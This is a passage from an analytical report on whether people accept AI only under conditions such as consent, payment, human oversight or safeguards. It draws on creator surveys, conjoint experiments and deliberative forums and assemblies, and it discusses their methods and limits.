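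Even explicit consent may not be enough if people feel unable to refuse. In Talbot Mills Research's June focus groups, participants discussed employers who use AI to monitor their staff. They thought consent was necessary, but many argued that a worker who agrees in order to keep her job has not chosen freely. They found some practices, such as audio recording in workers' homes, unacceptable even if the worker agreed.

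### What creators want

Creators have been more united than the public. The Authors Guild's *90 Percent of Writers Believe Authors Should Be Compensated*, an early US survey, found almost unanimous support for payment among the writers who responded. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects fees for writers, ran the largest British survey to get writers' views on AI licences it might run. It emailed its members and advertised the survey on social media in the summer of 2024, and 13,574 people chose to respond.

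ALCS's *A Brave New World* reports separate questions on permission, credit and payment. Of those who responded, 91% thought AI developers should ask permission to use their work, 87% wanted credit, and 96% wanted payment even if they received no credit. The permission and payment figures imply that at least 87% wanted both. Agreement was so high on each question that the answers cannot show which condition mattered more.

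Publishers Weekly read the results as showing that authors were not necessarily opposed to AI training if they had given permission and received fair compensation and credit. But a writer who would refuse every request still has good reason to say that developers should ask. One respondent called the right to refuse "more important to me than payment". Another feared that taking money would mean condoning a practice she strongly opposed. A third would accept money only as compensation for theft, and did not want it to imply permission after the fact.

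A survey by Adobe, which sells creative software with AI features, shows the same difficulty with consent. *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) surveyed nearly 2,000 creative workers in the US, the UK and Japan and sorted them into four groups by their attitudes to AI. In the largest group, whose members were open to AI but not fully convinced, 92% agreed that AI should not be trained on artists' work without consent, although 86% said that AI had been good for their own work. In the most sceptical group, 97% agreed, but 39% were strictly against AI in creative work, so many of them would presumably refuse if a company asked for their consent.

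Strength of feeling varied more than agreement did. Among illustrators, 48% strongly agreed that training requires consent, compared with 32% of video professionals. Writers' views also vary with how much they use AI, much as British voters' views do. Publishers Weekly's *New Report Examines Writers Attitudes Toward AI* (2025) describes a survey in which nearly all non-users and 61% of advanced users were concerned about AI training on copyrighted text.

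Many creators gave these answers without knowing whether a developer had already used their work. In the ALCS survey, 77% did not know and 8% believed one had. Only 7% of those who believed this said they or their publisher had given permission. Knowledge has probably spread since, as journalists have made it possible to search some of the pirated collections that developers used. In the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 59% of novelists said they knew AI companies had trained on their work without permission or payment. However, novelists may always have been better informed than the academics and journalists in the ALCS survey.

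### The price of a licence

Few surveys ask creators whether payment would affect their willingness to allow AI training on their work. *Australian Authors’ Sentiment on Generative AI* (Liang, Barrington and colleagues, 2025) reports one that did. With help from the Australian Society of Authors, the researchers surveyed 419 of its members in November and December 2024. They asked whether members would allow training with or without compensation, and what minimum payment they would require.

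Of the authors surveyed, 79% would not allow AI training on their existing work, whether or not they were paid, and 77% said the same about future work. About three quarters of the 21% who would allow training on existing work expected money. So roughly 16% of all the authors surveyed would allow it only if paid, and about 5% did not require payment.

The same authors would look like firm supporters of payment in most other polls. Liang and colleagues asked them whether it was fair to train AI on writers' and illustrators' work without compensation, and 91% called it unfair. At least 70% must have both called unpaid training unfair and refused to allow training even for money. A pollster who asked only the fairness question could easily have reported that nine in ten authors would accept AI training if companies paid.

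Among authors who wanted money, half would accept less than A$1,000 per work. Another 35% would require between A$1,000 and A$10,000, and most of the rest wanted more than that but less than A$100,000. Combining these prices with the refusals gives a rough idea of what a developer could buy:

| Offer for each existing work | Authors who would agree |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Just under A$1,000 | 13% |
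| Just under A$10,000 | 19% |
| Any amount | 21% |

The prices come from fewer than 70 people, so the middle rows are especially uncertain. The survey also predates the news that Meta had trained on a large pirated library of books, and that news may have hardened opinion.

Liang and colleagues argue that if authors cared only about commercial value, they would have been more willing to license their older work or to accept a high enough price. They were not, so the researchers conclude that they refused for ethical as well as economic reasons. However, 70% of the authors thought it at least possible that AI would replace or substantially diminish their paid work. An author who expects to lose her career could turn down A$10,000 for purely financial reasons, although withholding a single book would do little to protect her. The offer was also imaginary, so, as with data centres, refusing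 it cost nothing.

The ALCS survey seems to point the other way. In it, 81% of respondents said they would want to join a collective licence if ALCS could obtain compensation and individual licences were not practical. Under such a licence, one organisation licenses the work of many writers and distributes the money. British writers may be more accustomed to these schemes, and ALCS members in particular already receive money from them. But the questions also differed, much as they did in the two surveys on payments for data centres. The Australian authors could say that no payment would be enough. ALCS asked writers to assume that it had secured payment, and many believed that companies would use their work anyway. A writer who would have preferred to refuse might still join on those terms because a small fee is better than nothing.

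### Separating consent from payment

Creators' organisations usually demand both consent and payment. The Writers' Guild of Great Britain, quoted in IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted*, said "Creators must give their explicit consent, and they must be paid." In the UK consultation, 88% of online respondents wanted licences, which would normally involve both as well. To separate the two conditions, a pollster would need to ask about training with permission but no payment, and about training with payment but no chance to refuse.

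In a survey of Australian authors, only about 5% would give permission for AI training without requiring money. They were asked what they would allow, which presupposes a right to refuse. The survey did not cover a law that would let companies train on any book for a set fee. An author who had refused every price might prefer such a law to the unpaid training that already happens, or might think it worse because it would make the practice legal.

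The ALCS survey comes nearest to the second case. It asked writers to assume that companies had already trained on their work, when it was too late to refuse, and 92% wanted compensation. This doesn't show that payment would have made the training acceptable to them. The collective licence is a closer test, since writers would be paid without approving each use. In the survey, 91% wanted to be asked for permission and 81% were willing to join a collective licence, so most of those who wanted to be asked must also have been willing to join. But 72% wanted to keep the right to opt out, so for many writers payment did not remove the need for some form of consent.

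## Survey experiments that vary the conditions

The polls of writers could hardly separate permission from payment, because nearly everyone who wanted one also wanted the other. Conjoint experiments can separate such conditions because they vary each one independently. They can also include features that polls on conditions usually leave out, such as how well an AI system works and what it costs.

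### How a conjoint experiment measures a condition

Suppose researchers want to know how much permission matters to photographers compared with money. They describe offers from AI companies that either ask before using a picture or do not, and that pay either $5 or $20. A computer picks two of the four possible offers at random, the photographer chooses one, and the process repeats with a new pair. Because the features vary at random, offers with permission pay no more on average than offers without it. If photographers choose the offers with permission more often, permission must be the reason.

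Ana cares most about permission and considers the money only if both companies ask or neither does. Ben, another photographer, cares most about money. If two offers pay the same, he prefers the company that doesn't ask, because he dislikes paperwork. There are six possible pairs, and each offer appears in three of them:

| Offer | Times Ana chooses it | Times Ben chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission, $20 | 3 | 2 |
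| Permission, $5 | 2 | 0 |
| No permission, $20 | 1 | 3 |
| No permission, $5 | 0 | 1 |

The two offers with permission appear six times, and Ana chooses them five times, so her marginal mean for permission is 83%. Her marginal mean for offers without permission is one in six, or 17%. The difference, 67 percentage points, is the average effect of permission, which researchers call the average marginal component effect. Her marginal means for the higher and lower payments are 67% and 33%, so the average effect of the higher payment is 33 points. Ben's average effects are 67 points for the higher payment and minus 33 for permission.

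Ana has to choose one offer from every pair, so her marginal means average 50% and do not show whether she would accept any of the offers. A photographer who would refuse all four offers could have the same marginal means as one who would accept all four. Researchers can count switchers only if respondents can also answer "neither" or can accept or refuse each offer separately.

### Safety and innovation in seven countries

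In a real study, each person sees only some of the possible pairs, and researchers pool the answers. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment on AI regulation had three features with two versions each, which made eight possible proposals. They asked about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Before each topic, respondents read about its benefits and risks at similar length, partly so that "innovation" would not sound more abstract than "safety".

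The 12-point gap means that respondents chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. That understates the preference for safety, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim and the choice could not depend on it. Dividing 12 by the remaining 57% gives a gap of 21 points, so respondents chose safety about 60% of the time when the aims differed. The same calculation raises the gaps for the other two features, who regulates and at what level, from about 3 points to about 5.

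A feature can have a small average effect because people do not care about it, or because their opposing preferences cancel out. Respondents in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred governments to technology firms as regulators, while Brazilians slightly preferred firms. Respondents in five countries favoured international regulation, but Chinese respondents favoured national regulation and Americans had no clear preference. Respondents in every country preferred safety, although in China the preference was too small to rule out chance. People with high incomes, high education levels and professional or managerial jobs also preferred safety, but by about 8.5 points less than people with none of these advantages.

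Lundgren and Tallberg took the high average ratings as a sign that support for regulation does not depend on specific designs. However, every proposal was a form of regulation and none had a stated cost, so respondents had little reason to oppose any of them. A high average could also include many people who approve of safety rules but oppose innovation rules. These people would be conditional supporters in the strict sense, and the researchers could count them because each person rated 18 proposals.

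Economic concerns may explain some of the differences between countries. In *Public preferences for governing AI technology* (2022), Ehret ran a conjoint experiment in Germany, the UK, India, Chile and China that varied both the economic consequences of AI systems and normative features such as transparency, privacy and discrimination. Both strongly affected whether people wanted to restrict or prohibit a system, and the importance of the normative features differed considerably between countries. Lundgren and Tallberg cite this study when they suggest that safety had a smaller lead in China and India because people there put more weight on economic growth.

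### Accuracy, cost and human involvement in public services

Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents judged rules in general terms. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked about specific systems, with prices and error rates. They surveyed 2,143 UK residents in December 2019, almost three years before ChatGPT. Respondents compared five pairs of AI-assisted systems for deciding on work visas and five pairs for parking permits. Half of them read that local officials had little discretion over parking permits, and the other half that officials had a lot. The table gives the average effect of each change on how often people chose a system, in percentage points:

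| Change | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 99% instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost of £100 instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No right of appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No sharing of personal data | not tested | +7 | +8 |
| No information about how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Officials make 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

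Accuracy and cost had much larger effects than human involvement or transparency. Raising the accuracy of the visa system from 80% to 90% added 8 points, twice as much as giving officials three quarters of the decision. For parking permit decisions that involved much discretion, the effect of 75% human involvement was indistinguishable from zero, and respondents preferred systems in which officials made only 25% of the decision. Perhaps they feared that officials would use their discretion unfairly.

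The ranking depends partly on the versions the researchers chose. Raising accuracy from 80% to 99% cuts wrong decisions from one in five to one in a hundred. If the choice had been between 97% and 99%, accuracy might have mattered less than the right to appeal. Cost also mattered more for parking permits, which respondents might have to buy themselves, than for visas. Even in the systems with no human involvement, an administrator "processes the application" while the algorithm makes the whole decision, which may have reassured respondents who wanted a person there.

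Control did matter when it took the form of an appeal. Removing the right of appeal lowered support for a system by 9 to 12 points, and in each of the three tasks this effect was larger than that of human involvement. For parking permits with little discretion, it reduced support about as much as raising the price from £10 to £50. So on average these respondents treated an appeal as worth roughly £40, although nobody had to pay.

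Horvath and colleagues also expected people to tolerate an inaccurate or expensive system more if humans were more involved, but found little evidence of this. The main exception was parking permits with little discretion, where a high price put people off less if officials made 75% of the decision. This could mean people accept paying more for human work, but with so many combinations tested, one or two would probably stand out by chance.

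### Doctors and medical AI

Patients seem to value a doctor's involvement much more than permit applicants value an official's. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,000 US adults for *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*. Participants compared pairs of imaginary visits in which AI helped to diagnose a rash (Wighton, *Medical AI*, 2026). Better performance, a clinician's presence, approval by the Food and Drug Administration, national or local certification, and representative training data all increased trust and made people more likely to choose a visit.

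In *Factors influencing public confidence in AI-driven healthcare*, Brady (2026) reports that adults were 32.5% more likely to trust AI that performed at least as well as a medical professional, and 18.4% more likely to book a visit if a clinician was present. The first figure measures trust and the second measures choice, so comparing them doesn't show how much more performance matters than a clinician's presence. However, Wighton reports that performance was the strongest factor in both trust and choice.

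The University of Michigan's press summary, *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, emphasizes the doctor instead. "As long as" suggests that patients would accept AI with a doctor present and refuse it otherwise. But the experiment compared AI-assisted visits with each other, so it supports the weaker claim that people are, on average, more willing to choose AI if a clinician is there.

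In a smaller study, human oversight mattered about as much as performance. Zhu (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, describes two experiments with 340 US volunteers who had recently seen a doctor. They imagined that their health care provider had recommended a smartwatch app that uses AI to detect an irregular heartbeat. In the first experiment, they compared 16 pairs of product labels and said which device they would trust more and which they would rather use. The table gives the effects in percentage points:

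| Information on the label | Trust | Use |
|---|---|---|
| A health care provider verifies the results | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| The device improves on usual care | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Performance is high, not low | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| A regulator has approved the device | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| Data sharing is opt-in, not opt-out | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| Experts endorse the device | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Validation was external, not internal | 2.8 | 3.6 |
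| Safety checks are proactive, not reactive | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The top four differ by only a few points, and the margins of error for oversight and performance overlap. Oversight raised willingness to use the device by 30 points among people aged 55 or older, but by only 13 or 14 among younger people. Its effect was also much larger among people who knew little about AI. The volunteers were better educated than the public, with 78% holding at least a bachelor's degree, so the average could differ in a representative sample.

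In the second experiment, the same people rated labels one at a time. High performance raised the odds of a higher score for intention to use the device by 59%, oversight by 47% and regulatory approval by 73%. Opt-in data sharing, which had added 11 points in a direct comparison, made no detectable difference. People apparently preferred opt-in only when they could compare it with the alternative. Since patients usually consider one device at a time, the second result may better predict what they would do in a clinic.

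The contrast with Horvath and colleagues' results may stem from the humans' different roles. In Zhu's study the provider verifies what the AI has found, whereas in Horvath's the officials take over a percentage of the decision, which is hard to picture. People may also trust their own doctor more than the Home Office or the local council, and a missed heart condition is more serious than a refused parking permit. Because the studies differ in all these ways, comparing them cannot show which difference matters most.

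### What people assume when nobody mentions a condition

Zhu offers a possible explanation for the weak effects of privacy and safety checks. Every version of the labels included phrases such as "deidentified data" and "device will be audited", which may have suggested that basic protections were already in place. If people assume that a condition is met, they have little reason to favor a product for meeting it.

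The experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, in which people judged a company project whose AI model they believed to have experiences of its own, tests this idea more directly, because one version did not mention safeguards. It took place in May 2024, with US adults and AI researchers as participants. The safeguards in question would reduce the likelihood of painful experiences for the AI, so they protected the system and not its users. These are the shares who somewhat or strongly supported the project:

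| What participants read | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| There are no safeguards | 21% | 22% |
| Nothing about safeguards | 42% | 54% |
| There are safeguards | 48% | 56% |

Telling participants that there were no safeguards reduced support by an average of 0.90 points on a five-point scale, compared with the neutral version. Telling them that there were safeguards made no significant difference. Participants seem to have assumed that a technology company would take precautions, or at least to have judged the project as if it would.

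The apparent number of switchers therefore depends on which versions are compared. Public support rises from 21% with no safeguards to 48% with them, so at least 28% of the public would support the project only with safeguards. Comparing the neutral version with the safeguards version gives a minimum of only 7%, which is within the margin of error. A pollster who made only the second comparison could conclude that safeguards hardly matter, when many people were already counting on them as they answered the neutral version.

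Most participants had probably never thought about whether an AI could be in pain, so another explanation is that the version without safeguards raised the possibility without reassuring them. People who read the neutral version would then have assumed nothing about safeguards, because the problem did not occur to them. The researchers could have distinguished the two explanations by asking those people afterwards what precautions they thought the company had taken.

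People do not assume that every condition is met. In Zhu's experiments, labels that mentioned regulatory approval or a provider's oversight did better than labels that didn't, even when people saw only one label at a time. People may assume that a company has some safeguards, but not that a doctor will check a reading from their watch.

### Whether average effects show what most people want

In *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (2022), the political scientists Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik object to describing a positive average effect as what "people prefer", as researchers often do. They argue that the effect can be positive even if most people prefer the opposite, because it combines the direction of people's preferences with their intensity. A minority with strong views can therefore outweigh a majority with weak ones.

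Ana and Ben illustrate the problem. Suppose that 40% of photographers are like Ana and 60% are like Ben. The average effect of permission is then

0.4 × 67 − 0.6 × 33 ≈ 7 points

A researcher might report that photographers prefer companies that ask for permission, even though 60% of photographers would choose the offer without permission if two offers were otherwise identical.

Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues reply in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* (2023) that the average effect is still useful because it measures how much a feature changes a candidate's expected share of the vote. Elections involve many issues at once, and a voter who cares intensely about one issue is more likely to change sides over it. In the example, a company that started asking for permission would gain 7 points on average against randomly chosen competitors. It would win over people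 like Ana even from companies that paid more, but would lose people like Ben only to companies that paid the same.

This defence works for a company deciding what to offer or a party deciding what to promise. But journalists and policymakers tend to use such results to claim that most people want a condition, and the objection by Abramson and colleagues still holds against that claim.

Even a result as clear as Lundgren and Tallberg's does not show that most respondents prefer safety to innovation. Suppose that each respondent ranks the eight proposals consistently and prefers either safety or innovation when everything else is equal. Someone who puts safety first always chooses it when the two proposals' aims differ. Someone who slightly prefers innovation, but cares more about who regulates and at what level, may still choose safety in up to 37.5% of those pairs. If safety is chosen about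 60% of the time overall, the share of respondents who prefer it could therefore be anywhere from 37% to 97%.

A majority probably prefers safety, since few people are likely to have such strong views about whether ministries or firms should write the rules. The data could settle the question, because the way the pairs were generated means that about one in seven, or some 18,000 choices, should have differed only in their aim. The percentage of those choices that favored safety would directly estimate how many people prefer it, all else being equal.

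### Why popular conditions can carry little weight

Horvath and colleagues' results look hard to reconcile with the polls on human control, in which more than eight in ten Americans wanted an off switch for the most powerful AI. Part of the explanation is that a poll on a single condition measures how many people want it, while a conjoint experiment measures how often it determines their choice. Even a condition that everyone wants may determine very few choices.

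In the visa task, for example, the systems varied in human involvement and five other features: accuracy, developer and cost (three versions each), and transparency and the right of appeal (two versions each). Those five features make 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations, so two systems would match on all of them only about once in 108 pairs. If every respondent wanted as much human involvement as possible, but considered it only when the other features matched, the average effect of going from no involvement to 75% would be less than one percentage point, even though a poll would find 100% in favour. The 4-point effect that Horvath and colleagues found is therefore compatible with almost universal support for human involvement, as long as most people care more about something else.

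Polls tend to present a condition such as human control without any drawback, whereas a conjoint experiment may pair it with a higher price or more mistakes. This makes the choice more realistic, though still hypothetical.

Almost everyone also prefers better performance and lower cost, such as a more accurate diagnosis or a cheaper permit, so these preferences add up across respondents. Opinions on human involvement are more divided. Horvath and colleagues found that people who usually prefer to deal with an official favoured visa systems with more human involvement, while it made little difference to people who prefer to use an app. Averaging the two groups makes the effect look weak, although human involvement may be quite important to the first group.

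When people weigh other conditions against performance, the conditions that still matter most to them are often those that protect performance. An appeal can correct a wrong decision, and a doctor who verifies a reading may catch an error, so someone who cares only about accuracy has a reason to want both. That person has less reason to want an official to make 75% of a parking decision, particularly if they think the official would make more mistakes than the algorithm.

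## What people accept after deliberation

People usually answer a poll or conjoint experiment within minutes, often about a system they have never thought about. Deliberative studies give participants days to question experts and argue with strangers. These studies can show whether people still care about a condition after hearing the case against it.

### Polls and assemblies

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll at Stanford in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes its goal as revealing what a small, representative sample of the public would think given the time and resources to consider an issue properly. Participants don't have to agree, and the organisers measure how far their opinions move.

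A citizens' assembly ends with recommendations instead. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* defines it as a group of people selected at random to reflect the make-up of the population, who explore an issue and recommend policies. In an assembly, Ana would help write the proposals about photographs rather than rate someone else's, as she would in a deliberative poll, so she could raise a condition that no pollster had thought of. But recommendations don't show how many members would reject a practice if a condition were not met, and most assemblies are too small to estimate percentages for a whole country.

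### The 2023 Meta forum

Meta's October 2023 forum on chatbots used separate samples from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. YouGov interviewed more than 16,000 people, about a third of whom were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of those interested, and 1,545 attended. Another 1,502 formed the control group, and 1,108 of them completed the second survey. Software ran the video discussions, managing the speaking queue and prompting people who had not spoken.

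The American answers before deliberation have already shown how support grew as the proposals on past conversations added conditions. Chang and colleagues also give the answers afterwards. This table shows the percentages in favour:

| Chatbots should use past conversations... | US before | US after | Germany before | Germany after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even if the user is not informed | 43.7% | 34.0% | 33.7% | 24.7% |
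| if the user is informed | 67.2% | 74.5% | 77.0% | 74.4% |
| if the user is informed and can see and delete the history | 67.3% | 78.0% | 78.2% | 81.4% |

In both countries, deliberation widened the gap between the first proposal and the other two. The limits on the share of switchers rose too:

| Switchers on being informed | US before | US after | Germany before | Germany after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
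| Fewest possible | 23.5% | 40.5% | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| Most possible | 56.3% | 66.0% | 66.3% | 74.4% |
| Fewest possible, if only open opponents count as rejecting | 2.9% | 26.3% | 26.4% | 36.5% |

The last row changed most in the US. Before the forum, so many Americans were undecided about uninformed use that hardly any may have both opposed it and favoured the informed version. Afterwards, at least a quarter held both views. Deliberation gave a definite conditional position to many people who had previously had a vague one or none.

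After deliberation, support in the US was 44 points higher for the full set of conditions than for uninformed use, and informing users accounted for about nine tenths of the difference. The proportion was similar in Germany. The right to see and delete the history added 3.5 points in the US and 7 in Germany. Up to a quarter of participants in each country could have supported the use only once this right was added, but only if many others had favoured informed use and then withdrawn their support when users gained the extra right. There is no obvious reason why they would, so the true shares are probably close to 3.5% and 7%.

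The right to delete had a larger effect on how strongly people supported the proposals. Participants rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). After deliberation, the right to delete raised the average rating by about half a point in the US and three quarters of a point in Germany, compared with only 0.1 and 0.25 before deliberation. Many people who would have accepted informed use anyway seem to have supported it more strongly when users could also delete their history.

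The forum's condition that users be "informed" was weak. Hewitt and colleagues, who reused the forum's questions in their own experiment, list them with a note that defines informing users as "somehow reminding or notifying them" about the chatbot's design. Even a notification like the Instagram message that most German users in noyb's survey did not remember would satisfy that definition. The forum's results therefore show how much people value being told, but not whether they would be satisfied with the way companies usually tell them.

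### Stricter, more accepting, or both

Some of the changes in the first table would have happened without the forum. The average rating for uninformed use also fell among American controls, by 0.37 points, compared with 0.97 among participants. Something other than the forum must therefore explain more than a third of the participants' drop. Perhaps the first survey made people think about their old conversations.

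Chang and colleagues allow for this by subtracting the change in the control group's average from the change in the participants' average. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level:

| Effect of deliberation on the average rating (0–10) | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User not informed | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| User informed | +0.05 | −0.39 | +0.90* | 0.00 |
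| User informed and able to delete | +0.57* | +0.33 | +0.99* | +0.51* |

Deliberation made people both stricter about conditions and more accepting once the conditions were met, but the evidence for the first effect is stronger. Ratings for use without informing users fell relative to the control group in all four countries, though the German result could be due to chance. Deliberation made people more favourable to informed use only in Spain. In the other three countries, acceptance grew only when users could also delete their history.

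The US figure for informed use is zero because participants' average rating rose no more than that of people who did not attend the weekend. The share of participants in favour did rise by more than seven points, but much of that increase probably came from people making up their minds. The share who answered "do not know" fell by five points and the middle group by three, while opponents gained one.

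Even the increase for deletion in the US is doubtful. American participants started half a point below the control group on that proposal, and after the forum both groups averaged 7.50. Deliberation may have persuaded the participants, or the organisers may by chance have recruited a group whose first answers were unusually low. The US comparison with the control group also gave significant results on only four of 36 questions, and about two would be expected by chance. The American result for uninformed use is more convincing, because the two groups started level and the result passed a stricter test of significance. Spain offers the best evidence for both effects, since its participants and controls began with nearly identical views on all three proposals.

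### Conditions on other uses of chatbots

The forum also asked about chatbots that are as humanlike as possible. After deliberation, 18.7% of Americans favoured them even if the user was not informed, and 51.7% did if the user was informed. At least 33% of Americans would therefore accept a humanlike chatbot only if users were informed. In Germany, at least 43% would. Even when users were informed, 31% of Americans and 26% of Germans opposed humanlike chatbots.

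Informing users did even less to make romantic uses acceptable. Only 36.6% of Americans thought informed users should be able to use chatbots in any way they liked, "including romantic relationships". More, 41.8%, favoured letting users interact with chatbots in any legal way "regardless of whether they are informed". Taken literally, the second proposal is more permissive, but it does not mention romance. For many participants, the use itself evidently mattered more than whether the user was informed. Alice Siu, one of the organisers, writes in Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* that people are open to various uses of chatbots as long as they are properly informed, which fits the results on memory better than those on romance.

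People also became less demanding about how often a chatbot should disclose that it is a machine. After deliberation, the share who wanted a reminder with every answer fell from a third to 19% in the United States and from 22% to 6% in Spain. Having thought about what constant reminders would be like, most of these people moved towards occasional reminders or a single notice at registration, and very few decided that disclosure was unnecessary. An ordinary poll might have recorded their first answer as a demand for the strictest rule.

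Deliberation made little difference when the condition was permission. After the forum, 43.4% of Americans favoured personalising a chatbot with people's online activity when the proposal did not mention permission, and 70.6% when it did. The figures for Germany were 32.1% and 58.4%. At least a quarter of people in each country therefore approved only when the proposal mentioned permission, but participants' ratings did not change significantly compared with the control group's. Only the proposals on past conversations included a version that ruled the condition out, so deliberation may have turned people against secrecy more than against the use of personal data.

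### Later forums on AI agents

In October 2024, Meta and Stanford held a forum on AI agents, which carry out tasks for users as well as answer questions. The forum had 887 participants from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, according to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*. Another 1,033 people formed the control group, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). CDDRL is Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law.

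Stanford CDDRL's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that participants again supported letting AI remember earlier conversations, "especially if transparency and user controls are in place". That condition is closer to "more willing if" than to "only if". Participants also favoured humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues, whereas Americans and Germans in the 2023 forum were divided over humanlike chatbots. The two forums differed in countries, year and questions, so this contrast is not good evidence of a cultural difference.

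Conditions seem to matter more when an agent can do serious damage. In November 2025, Stanford ran a forum for Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash, with 503 participants in the US and India. *People Shaping AI*, from the university's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to the riskier tasks if they had privacy protections or control over the agent, for example if it needed their approval before completing an action. A person who lets an agent prepare a bank transfer but has to approve it can still stop the transfer, and approving it takes only a few seconds.

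These forums all considered what companies should build. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a deliberative poll, also held in October 2025, on what the law should require. The poll's proposals came from the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which covers algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as work, health care and housing. Conditions have a different role here, because a job applicant often cannot avoid an employer's software by choosing another product. The poll had 202 participants from across the US and a control group of 273, plus 52 participants and 67 controls from Colorado. A percentage based on 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the Colorado sample is much too small to estimate the share of switchers precisely.

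### The Swiss assembly

The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised a citizens' assembly for French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected residents. 734 completed a survey, and 177 of those were willing to give up four days. The organisers drew 40 members from this last group, adjusting the odds to balance age, sex, education and politics.

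The survey found little outright rejection of AI. Only 13% of respondents had used no AI tool in the past year, and 62% were satisfied with the tools they had used, but 70% wanted the authorities to regulate AI development strictly. Ninety percent agreed that AI systems should always tell users they are dealing with a machine, and 2% disagreed.

Over two weekends in November 2025, the 40 members heard from experts and politicians, chose five issues and approved 20 proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, independent audits, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also wanted authors to be able to refuse to let AI use or modify their work. None of the proposals includes payment to authors, although stronger copyright protection might lead to it. On this evidence, the assembly put consent first, whereas British writers in the ALCS survey were slightly more united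 on payment than on consent.

Members of the assembly also proposed a form of transparency that polls rarely offer, a certificate with a tamper-proof digital signature for work made by people, instead of a label for work made by machines. Human creators would be responsible for using it, and they have more reason to do so than a company has to advertise that its text came from a machine. Members also wanted everyone to remain free to choose whether to use AI at all, a condition that most polls on AI products take for granted.

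In an exit survey, 39 members of the assembly viewed AI significantly more favourably on average than they had before, even though they had been writing rules to restrict it. This was much like the pattern among Spanish participants in Meta's forum. But the assembly had no control group, and its 40 members had volunteered to spend four days at an AI centre, so they may have been unusually inclined to like AI.

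### Who takes part and who sets the questions

Deliberative studies lose people at every stage. Fewer than one in ten of the people YouGov interviewed for the 2023 forum took part in the deliberations. Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative. The organisers weighted the results by age, gender and education, but weighting cannot correct for interest in the subject. About 60% of participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot less than a year after ChatGPT's launch, which suggests they were keener on the technology than most people.

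The organisers' main defence is the control group, which is good evidence against the charge that opinions would have changed anyway. It is less helpful on self-selection, because the controls had also expressed interest, so it cannot show how people who refused the invitation would have responded to the arguments. Participation also differed, with only 39% of the people invited to the forum attending and 74% of the controls completing their much easier task. In Germany, participants and controls already gave significantly different answers to 13 of 36 questions before the forum, so comparisons there need extra caution.

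The EPFL organisers checked for self-selection at each step. Of the people willing to attend, 49% had a degree, compared with 44% of other respondents, and 7% placed themselves on the political right, compared with 11%. The draw reduced the share with degrees to 37.5% and raised the share on the right to 8%. However, only about a tenth of the people contacted had answered the survey, and the organisers suggest that the technical subject put off those who knew little about AI.

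A sponsor can shape the result of a deliberation before participants arrive. Meta selected the four countries for the 2023 forum and collaborated on its design. The proposals on users' past conversations all described the purpose in attractive terms, as offering "the best user experience", and none offered to pay users for their conversations. The Swiss assembly chose its own issues, but its host, EPFL, also had an interest in some of the answers. A professor from the EPFL AI Center spoke on both of the first two days, and one proposal called for lasting public funding of AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. Members nevertheless rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11.

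A citizens' jury in Brussels shows how much framing can restrict what jurors discuss. Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) helped to organise the jury and criticise it in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*. The jurors considered an imaginary AI system that would decide which households got electricity during a shortage. The organisers selected 20 jurors from about 100 volunteers, but only 14 came to the first session and nine to the last. Because the jury was part of a research project on AI, the researchers told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should be used for this at all. One juror complained afterwards that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary".

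The jury produced seven principles, such as fairness, privacy and transparency, each with a requirement that the system "must" meet. Pop Stefanija and Heyman concede that the list resembles the abstract principles that experts write without consulting anyone. This was partly because the system did not exist, so the researchers could not tell jurors what data it would use or how it would reach decisions. For a study of conditional acceptance, the more serious problem is that jurors were discouraged from asking whether there should be such a system at all. A juror who would accept the system if it protected privacy and a juror who wanted no such system could both have approved the same list. When the jurors had to choose between two imaginary households, they found the decision so difficult that the exercise raised doubts about whether AI should make it, which was close to the question they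 had been discouraged from asking.

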